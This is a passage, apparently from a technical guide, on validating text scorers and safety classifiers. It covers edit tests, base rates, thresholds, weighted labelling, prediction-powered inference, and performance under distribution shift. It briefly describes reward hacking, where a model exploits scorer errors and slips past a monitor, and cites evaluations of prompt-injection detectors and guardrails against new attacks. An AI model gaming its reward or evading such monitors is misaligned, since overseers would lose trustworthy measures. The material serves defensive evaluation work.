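The 78% may be less damning than it sounds, because Li and colleagues computed their topic features from word frequencies. Unless they removed words like "thanks", those features include the words people ordinarily use to express gratitude. A team therefore has to decide which words belong to the property and which to the topic before it runs this test. For falsifiability, sentence length and formality are safer features to use than a full set of word counts, which would include the dates and numbers that help make many claims testable.

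The definition, the examples and all five cards also apply to entailment models, but the stability card needs different variations. Li and colleagues switched between similar embedding models and between ways of combining word representations. For an entailment model, a team would vary the wording of the hypothesis, the way it splits long texts, and perhaps the model. Li and colleagues measure stability with an intraclass correlation, which was 0.85 for single versions of the gratitude score. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one version gives every text a higher score, which matters if the pipeline uses a fixed threshold.

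The protocol is based on a proof by Li and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, training without labels can't separate a property from topic and style, because different mixtures of them fit the data equally well. The proof doesn't directly apply to entailment models, which learn from labelled pairs and score a named hypothesis. Their scores can still mix a property with the text's topic, but only testing can show whether they do.

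Techniques that remove topic information from a stored embedding don't suit entailment models either, because these models process the text and hypothesis together. Li and colleagues also suggest subtracting the score of a rewritten text that keeps the topic but lacks the property, which works with entailment scores. If a report on flooding scores 0.82 for falsifiability and a version without its testable claims scores 0.75, only 0.07 of the score comes from those claims. But writing such versions automatically requires a model that can already recognise testable claims, and it might be simpler to use that model as the scorer.

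The outcomes card can include an outcome that the property shouldn't predict. If a falsifiability score predicts which day of the week someone posted a text, the score or the dataset probably has a flaw. The protocol is still a proposal. Li and colleagues haven't yet applied all of it to a dataset, and the gratitude example mainly covers two of the five cards.

### Edits that change one thing at a time

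Editing a text so that only the property changes shows how the score responds to that property, which correlations can't show. For example, a falsifiability score should drop a lot when "The new bus lane has cut the average journey by four minutes" is changed to "The new bus lane has improved journeys in the ways that matter", because the edit removes most of the testable content but keeps the subject and tone. The score should barely change if the original sentence is instead changed to "Buses get there four minutes quicker on average now they've got their own lane", which is less formal but keeps the testable content.

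With 50 pairs that differ in the property, a score unrelated to it would move in the right direction about 25 times by chance, and the probability of 33 or more is under 2%. The size of the change also matters. If removing the testable content lowers the score by 0.08 on average and making the text informal lowers it by 0.21, style affects the score more than the property does. Ramprasad and Wallace used this kind of comparison to find that stock phrases could raise some grounding scores as much as real corrections did. Someone should read every edited pair, because it is easy to change two things at once.

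Halterman and Keith apply the same idea to the instructions as well as the text. They study generative language models that label political texts using a codebook, a document that defines each category. Their seven tests check whether a model follows those definitions or relies on what it already associates with the category names.

| Test | What the model should do | Use with an entailment model |
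|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Return only labels in the codebook | Unnecessary, since it scores only the labels supplied |
| Definition recovery | Name the category when the text is that category's definition | Little use, since a definition of a threat isn't a threat |
| Codebook examples | Label the codebook's own examples correctly | Useful, and needs no new labels |
| Category order | Give the same answers when the order changes | Unnecessary if it scores each label separately |
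| Exclusion | Reject a category only when its exclusion applies | Possible, but trouble with negation could cause a failure |
| Generic labels | Follow the definitions when the names become "LABEL_1" and so on | Useful, by comparing the usual label with a definition that omits it |
| Swapped labels | Follow the definitions when the names trade places | Useful, by pairing a name with the wrong definition |

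For their exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook saying that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present. To pass, it has to answer correctly with both, with neither, and with each one alone.

Three of the four models Halterman and Keith started with did well on the first three tests, but changing the order of the categories affected all four. They ran the last three tests on two of the models. Both did poorly on the exclusion test and became less accurate with generic or swapped labels, so they were relying partly on the category names. In one comparison, a model did better with only the category names than with names and definitions. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or earlier, and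 current ones may follow a codebook much better.

The swapped-label test could be adapted to an entailment model with the hypothesis "This text is falsifiable, meaning that it uses formal language." If the scores stay close to those for "This text is falsifiable", the definition probably has little or no effect. If they move towards the scores for "This text uses formal language", the definition is affecting them. This is only a suggestion, and no study here has tried it on entailment models.

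### How often researchers run these tests

Most published work checks a score only against an existing measure. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that used a prompted language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks among them. The researchers who ran these tasks compared their results with human labels or another accepted measure for 39 of them, and reported no validation for 8. For 28 of the 42 tasks they did validate, they checked only one kind of validity.

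The earlier steps were often missing too. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. Some of the comparisons were also weak. In 8 tasks, researchers compared the model with an off-the-shelf text analysis tool, but in 6 of those they hadn't checked that the tool worked for their purpose.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 influential language-processing papers that proposed measures of social concepts. By their criteria, 11 papers fully established that their measure was reliable. Only one established that its measure agreed with an independent one, and none fully ruled out that its measure was tracking something else, although 11 tried.

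Neither survey is about entailment models, and both depend on judgements about what counts as a test. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks, reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement was only moderate (mean kappa 0.52).

### Whether agreement with coders is enough

Researchers disagree about how much a model's agreement with human coders proves. Pita says the usual advice in computational social science is to compare the model's labels with human ones, report F1 and kappa, and treat the model as validated if the figures are good. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses human classifications as the standard, but requires evidence that they are valid, such as a description of how the coders trained and how well they agreed.

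Pita objects that agreement shows only reliability, because it can't distinguish a model that detects the property from one that uses a shortcut. Pita proposes grain calibration as a remedy. Li and colleagues make a similar point about toxicity scores, which may match human labels partly because the model shares the annotators' dialect bias.

High agreement with coders can also hide errors that all go in the same direction. Suppose a scorer labels 1,000 texts from each of two groups, 10% of each group's texts are harmful, and the scorer agrees with coders on 95% of the 2,000 texts. If all 100 errors are false alarms about the second group, the scorer will label 20% of that group's texts harmful, twice the rate for the first group.

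Pita describes a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the errors were related to who was speaking. For one label, low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse the apparent relationship. Agreement was also poor, with a best average F1 of 0.41, so the study doesn't show that good agreement would have hidden the bias. A classifier trained on the human labels had biased errors for only one of the 19 labels.

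Agreement with human coders is some evidence that a score is valid, so Pita's view is too strict if it denies this. People and entailment models are fairly different instruments, so agreement between them rules out more explanations than agreement between two runs of one model. The evidence is weaker if the model was trained on similar human labels, or if the coders can't judge the property well themselves.

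For many practical jobs, agreement with human coders is enough. If a scorer only has to sort the same kind of complaints into the same queues as a company's staff already do, it hardly matters how it does so. The same is true of deciding which messages a moderator should read first. In both cases, the goal is to match the coders' judgement, and a fresh sample of their labels can show whether the scorer still does.

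Comparing groups, tracking a property over time, or testing a theory about it requires more than agreement. A company that wants to claim its new chatbot makes more falsifiable statements than the old one also needs the edit tests, because a more formal style could raise the score without changing what the chatbot claims.

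## How to check a scorer inside a safety pipeline

Suppose a chatbot company gets 100,000 messages a day, and 1% of them are harmful under its written policy. Its scorer flags 90% of the harmful messages (its recall, which medical statisticians call sensitivity) and doesn't flag 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). Each day it flags 900 harmful messages and 4,950 harmless ones, which together are 5.85% of all messages. Only about 15% of the flagged messages are harmful, even though the scorer's recall and specificity are both high.

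Precision is this low because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces many false alarms. The same scorer would have a precision of 67% if 10% of messages were harmful, and less than 2% if only 0.1% were. At a base rate of 1%, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1%, with no loss of recall, for half of the flagged messages to be harmful.

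A precision of 15% may be fine or hopeless, depending on what the pipeline does with a flagged message.

### Blocking, escalating, filtering and reporting

Cloudflare's customers can use the scores from its topic classifier to block a request, challenge it or only log it. Logging a harmless message does almost no damage, but blocking one annoys a user, and in the example this would happen 4,950 times a day. Before a team lets a scorer block messages, it needs to know the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, including the rate for groups likely to suffer more false alarms, such as speakers of a dialect. It also needs a good estimate of recall, because nobody looks at the messages that get through.

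Low precision matters less if flagged messages go to a person or a stronger model. Suppose the second stage confirms 95% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. It would check only 5.85% of the traffic and confirm 855 harmful messages and about 50 harmless ones, a precision of about 94%. But it can't recover the 100 harmful messages that the scorer missed, so recall is the figure to check first. The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent errors. If trigger words mislead both, the second stage will confirm more than 50 false alarms.

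A team filtering training data also needs to know which texts the scorer removes. In a collection of 10 million documents, 0.1% of them harmful, the same scorer would remove 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful documents and 499,500 harmless ones. Losing 5% of the harmless documents at random would probably do little damage. But if most of the harmless documents removed were medical texts or posts denouncing hate, the trained model would learn less about those subjects. The team can check for this by comparing the topics and sources of the removed documents with those of the whole collection.

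A scorer used to estimate how often something happens can make many errors, as long as the team knows its error rates. The raw share of flagged messages in the example is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. It could also rise next month just because users send more harmless messages of the kind that cause false alarms. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) makes a similar point about attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. These rates depend on both the model and the evaluator that decides which attempts count as successes.

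### Using the score as a training reward

Rewarding a model for high scores is the most demanding use of a scorer, because training finds whatever raises the score, including the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a scorer gives well-grounded answers about 0.90, but 2% of the answers a company's chatbot might write are ungrounded and still score 0.99. If the company scores one answer per question, this flaw affects 2% of answers. If the chatbot instead writes 100 answers and the company keeps the highest-scoring one, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) that it keeps one of these ungrounded answers.

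Training can go further than selection because it makes the model produce such answers more often. For example, Ramprasad and Wallace found that stock phrases could outscore real summaries on some grounding measures, so a model trained on one of those scores might learn to write only those phrases. Researchers call this reward hacking.

When a scorer supplies the reward for training a model, its accuracy on a fixed test set is weak evidence that it will work, because the trained model will write texts unlike those in the set. A team would have to have people rate new outputs throughout training and track a second measure that the training never uses. If the reward keeps rising while the human ratings stay flat, the model is probably exploiting errors in the scorer. The same scorer is a poor monitor for that model after training, because the bad answers that remain will mostly be ones the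 scorer rates highly.

### Deciding what each error costs

A team can't choose a threshold well until it has decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example, the current threshold misses 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 4,950 harmless ones. Suppose a stricter threshold has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99%, so it misses 200 and wrongly flags 990. The current threshold is better only if a miss is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm.

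Nobody will know exactly how the harm of a miss compares with that of a false alarm, but people can often say whether the ratio is nearer 5 or 500, and that may settle the choice. They should estimate the ratio before seeing the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick one that makes the existing threshold look right. The ratio also depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only adds a message to a reviewer's queue, a false alarm takes a minute of the reviewer's time. But wrongly blocking someone who is asking for help with self-harm could be worse than many misses.

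### Labelling messages that the scorer did not flag

The labelled messages should come from the company's own traffic and include some that the scorer did not flag. In many pipelines, reviewers see only flagged messages, so their labels can be used to measure the scorer's precision but not how many harmful messages it misses.

A simple random sample solves this problem but wastes effort when harm is rare, because 1,450 random messages would contain only about 15 harmful ones. The company can instead vary the sampling rate by score. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading cases near the threshold and oversampling rare categories that matter. The numbers below are invented.

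| Score | Messages | Share labelled | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 1 in 10 | 585 | 90 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,150 | 1 in 10 | 415 | 8 | 80 |
| Lower | 90,000 | 1 in 200 | 450 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, the company multiplies the number of harmful messages it found by 10 or 200, the inverse of the sampling rate. The estimated base rate is then 980 in 100,000, or 0.98%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 98 in 1,450, or 6.8%, because the sample contains far too many high-scoring messages.

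The estimated recall is 900 out of 980, or 92%, but this estimate is very uncertain. Finding no harmful messages among 450 low-scoring ones is consistent with up to 0.67% of that group being harmful, which would be about 600 messages and would lower recall to 57%. Harmful messages with very low scores are the hardest errors to find by sampling, so it is worth looking for them by other means, such as user complaints or a different kind of model. Messages found this way show what the scorer misses, but they can't be added to the weighted estimate because their chances of being found are unknown.

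The test should also include difficult harmless messages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a safety model for Russian and English, pairs each harmful prompt in its Russian development sets with a harmless one from the same field, such as a prompt about drugs with one about pharmacology. These pairs show whether a scorer can tell harm from subject matter. Results on them should be reported separately from results on the random sample, since real traffic contains a different mix.

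### What zero observed misses can show

A scorer that catches all 300 harmful messages in a test may still miss about 1% of harmful messages in use. A scorer with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the test rules out only miss rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases, so with 30 cases the miss rate could still be about 10%.

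All 300 messages have to be harmful. At a base rate of 1%, the company would need to label about 30,000 random messages to find that many. Using a public collection of harmful prompts is much cheaper, but the result then applies only to prompts like those in it.

Imperfect labelling raises the number further. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many records of AI agents' test runs someone must check, without finding a flaw, to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. A perfect checker would need about 60 records. Assuming that people notice 80% of flaws and an automated scanner notices 50%, people would need about 75 and the scanner about 120.

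Mohl and colleagues finished developing their scanners before running them on the test records, which is good practice, but the people who labelled those records could see the scanners' output. This probably helped them find flaws they would have overlooked, but it may also have made them agree with the scanners more often. A team can get most of the benefits of both independent labels and the scorer's help by having people first label each message without seeing its score, then look again at the messages where they and the scorer disagree.

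### Choosing the threshold and comparing alternatives

The threshold should come from one part of the labelled data and the reported error rates from another. For HALT-RAG, the hallucination detector, Goswami and Kurra chose the threshold with the best F1 among those with a precision of at least 0.70, and they seem to have measured precision on the same predictions. Precision was 0.712 for summaries and 0.706 for dialogue, so close to the limit that it could easily fall below 0.70 on new texts.

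The base rate is a much bigger problem for that limit. The detector flagged about 34% of the faithful summaries, so its precision at the same threshold would be about 0.12 if only 5% of summaries contained hallucinations instead of half. A team that needs a minimum precision therefore has to set the threshold using the base rate in its own traffic.

A few labels can correct a badly wrong threshold. In RLCDAlignBench, Guo and colleagues found that fitting Jev's threshold on ten labelled items raised F1 on tasks where Jev had rarely given scores above 0.5. On the benchmarks with validated labels, though, the same method lowered F1 by 0.025. Ten labels are also far too few to estimate the error rates at the fitted threshold.

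The scorer then needs to be compared with baselines. Guo and colleagues used three simple ones: flagging everything, using only the length of the response, and a classifier trained on word and letter patterns. Flagging everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) at a base rate of p, which is 0.67 if half the items are positive but 0.02 if 1% are. A scorer with an F1 of 0.65 is therefore slightly worse than flagging everything on a balanced test set, but much better on real traffic, where positives are rare.

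A current language model prompted as a judge is a harder baseline to beat, and a fair comparison needs more than one prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, which had to detect instructions that attackers had hidden in material such as emails. Depending on the prompt, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 19% of all harmless inputs, and 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

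The smaller scorer may be cheaper. Running Jev on the 19 benchmarks in RLCDAlignBench that normally use paid language-model judges cost $0.30, and the judges would cost 63 times as much at list prices. If a better judge is too expensive to run on every message, it can still serve as the second stage. The team should run both systems on the same labelled messages and read the ones on which they disagree, because two systems with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

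### Correcting a reported rate

When the aim is to report how much harm there is, a team can correct for the scorer's errors without fixing them. The Rogan–Gladen formula, from a 1978 paper about screening tests for disease, does this using recall and specificity:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 0.01, which is the true base rate of 1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula assumes the scorer flags a larger share of harmful items than of harmless ones. If the two shares are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate is useless.

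For a rare property, the result also depends heavily on the specificity. Suppose the company believes that the specificity is 95% but it has fallen to 94%. The scorer would flag 6.84% of messages, and the formula would give a rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If the specificity had instead risen to 96%, the estimate would be slightly below zero. A team that takes its specificity from a public benchmark is therefore likely to report a badly wrong rate.

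### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average error directly. People label a random sample of the messages, and the team uses the sample to estimate how far the scorer is off:

estimate = scorer's average on the unlabelled messages − average of (score − human label) on the labelled ones

Suppose people label 2,000 random messages and find 20 harmful ones (1%), while the scorer flags 117 of the same messages (5.85%). The scorer overstates the rate by 4.85 points in the sample. If it also flags 5.85% of the other 98,000 messages, the corrected estimate for them is 5.85% − 4.85% = 1%.

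Human labels alone had already given the 1% figure, so the method is only worth using if it narrows the uncertainty. Plain PPI can widen it, because every false alarm in the labelled sample adds noise to the correction. A later version, PPI++, weights the scorer's contribution by how informative the scorer is. A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all of these methods. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points, that the formulas give for 2,000 labelled and 98,000 unlabelled messages, with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

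| Method | 1% of messages harmful | 40% of messages harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 | ±2.15 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.14 | ±1.36 |
| PPI | ±0.97 | ±1.20 |
| PPI++ | ±0.41 | ±1.15 |

The scorer nearly halves the margin of error when harm is common. When harm is rare, plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen both do worse than ignoring the scorer, and PPI++ helps only slightly. A safety team counting rare events shouldn't expect 98,000 automatic scores to replace many human labels. Using the scorer's probabilities instead of yes/no flags might help more, if its ranking is good.

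Tests on real data also show modest savings. Chen and colleagues used language-model judges to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, with human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons at a time. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the true rate in 1,000 repetitions. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost uninformative, at 76 to 96 points wide.

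In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a judge on the safety benchmark R-Judge was off by about 13 points on average. The corrected intervals were valid despite this bias and 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

### Design-based supervised learning

Plain PPI assumes that every message had the same chance of getting a human label. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, allows the chances to differ, as long as the team set them and recorded them. It gives each labelled message a corrected value:

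corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / probability of being labelled

Unlabelled messages keep their predictions. Suppose ten similar messages are all harmful, the scorer predicts 0.2 for each, and the team labels one of them at random. The labelled message gets 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.2, which makes no sense as a probability. But the other nine predictions add up to 1.8, so the total is 10 and the average is 1, which is correct.

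Researchers can use the corrected values in later analyses, for example to test whether a new chatbot gives more harmful answers than the old one after accounting for the subject of the question. The correction matters when the scorer's errors are related to what the researchers are comparing. If the scorer gives more false alarms on the new chatbot's formal style, the raw scores would make that chatbot look worse than it is. The labelled messages correct for this bias on average.

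Both methods correct averages and relationships, but they don't change individual scores. A filter with 15% precision keeps that precision even if the company estimates the harm rate perfectly. Any mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the corrected estimate, as they do into a calibrated score.

Neither method works if people labelled only what the scorer flagged or what users reported, because some messages had no chance of being labelled. Both methods also need labels from the same period and population as the messages. Chen and colleagues leave for future work the problem of differences between the labelled data and the data in later use.

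### When the traffic differs from the test data

Fomin's main experiment measured how much a standard test can exaggerate a classifier's accuracy on new kinds of text. It used 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary prompts. The classifiers were linear probes, simple models that take a language model's internal activations as input.

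Fomin first pooled the datasets, trained on four fifths of the inputs and tested on the rest, repeating this until every input had been tested. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one left out, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Sharma and colleagues cite this result as evidence that safety classifiers perform worse on new data than in standard tests.

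The likely reason for the gap is that a classifier can succeed by recognising which dataset an input came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so recognising one of those revealed the correct label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But the gap also appeared on datasets that mixed attacks and harmless text. On the official test set of one dataset that was half attacks, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included the same source and 69.1% when it didn't. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

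These figures don't transfer directly to a zero-shot entailment model, which wasn't trained on any of the datasets, but they do apply to anything a team fits with labelled data, including a threshold, a calibration curve, a choice of hypothesis or a fine-tuned version of the model. Fomin found that even the best threshold varied widely with the dataset left out. A company can run the same test on its own traffic by leaving out one product, language or month at a time.

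Fomin also tested two ready-made detectors built on DeBERTa-v3-base, the same encoder that many entailment models use. One, from Protect AI, wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs but caught only 8% of the hidden instructions and none of the plainly harmful requests. The other, from Deepset, caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. Both models were trained to detect prompt injection, so missing harmful requests may not be a defect in the Protect AI model, but it would be a serious failure in a pipeline that relied on the model to catch them.

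New attacks can cause a larger drop. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the best safety model scored 91.0% on 1,300 public prompts but 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. The model may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new ones may have been harder, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Leaving out datasets doesn't test how the scorer handles new attacks, because none of those datasets contains prompts written to get past this particular scorer, so the team has to ask people to attack it.

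### Fixing the version and repeating the checks

A test result applies only to the exact configuration tested. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a language-model judge as one model combined with one specific prompt, so a new prompt makes a new judge. For an entailment scorer, the equivalent is the model, the template and the label text. Each version of the scorer should also specify the scoring formula, the threshold and how the software splits long texts, since changing any of them can change which messages the pipeline flags.

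The choice of test software can also affect a safety model's measured precision. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes two test programs that ran the same model on the same 945 chatbot responses. One recorded 15 more false alarms and one more miss than the other. Because only 6.5% of the responses were harmful, these few differences were enough to lower precision from 0.689 to 0.568.

Users of a hosted model can't always tell when it has changed. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran the same 200 items at the start of every session with Jev and compared the answers with the last accepted run. If the answers had drifted, they didn't combine results from before and after the drift. If a change affects 1% of answers, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will differ. The check takes little work because it needs no labels, but it can't show whether the new answers are better or worse.

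After any change to the configuration, the team should repeat the labelled test and choose the threshold again. Even when the software hasn't changed, the team should regularly label a small random sample of new traffic, because users and attackers change. An unchanged scorer gives the same message the same score, so repeating the test on the 200 fixed items can't reveal a change in traffic.

### Official guidance

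Government bodies began publishing advice on automated evaluation in 2026. The most relevant is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to check the grader for bias and poor calibration. It also suggests using PPI to make results from language-model judges more reliable.

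The guidance calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final test, with a separate handful set aside for early experiments. For a rare kind of harm, this split may leave too few positives. If a company has labelled 100 harmful messages, a 20% test set contains only 20 of them, and catching all 20 would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 14%. The guidance also says that the absolute number of items usually matters more than the percentages.

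It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards properties that machines can score easily and away from those the evaluators care about. This is a real risk with entailment models, because scoring a new property only requires writing a new sentence.

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on similar advice. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 and asked for comments by the end of March. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that estimates an automated grader's biases in the same analysis as the result researchers are trying to measure. A team could use this approach to check, for example, whether its scorer disagrees with people more often on long messages.

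This guidance is mainly for people who measure what language models can do. The international network's document doesn't cover tests of safeguards or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, the two areas where safety pipelines use scorers most. Its advice on human labels and separate test data is easy to apply to these pipelines, but it sets no minimum recall or precision for a filter that blocks messages, so each company has to choose its own.
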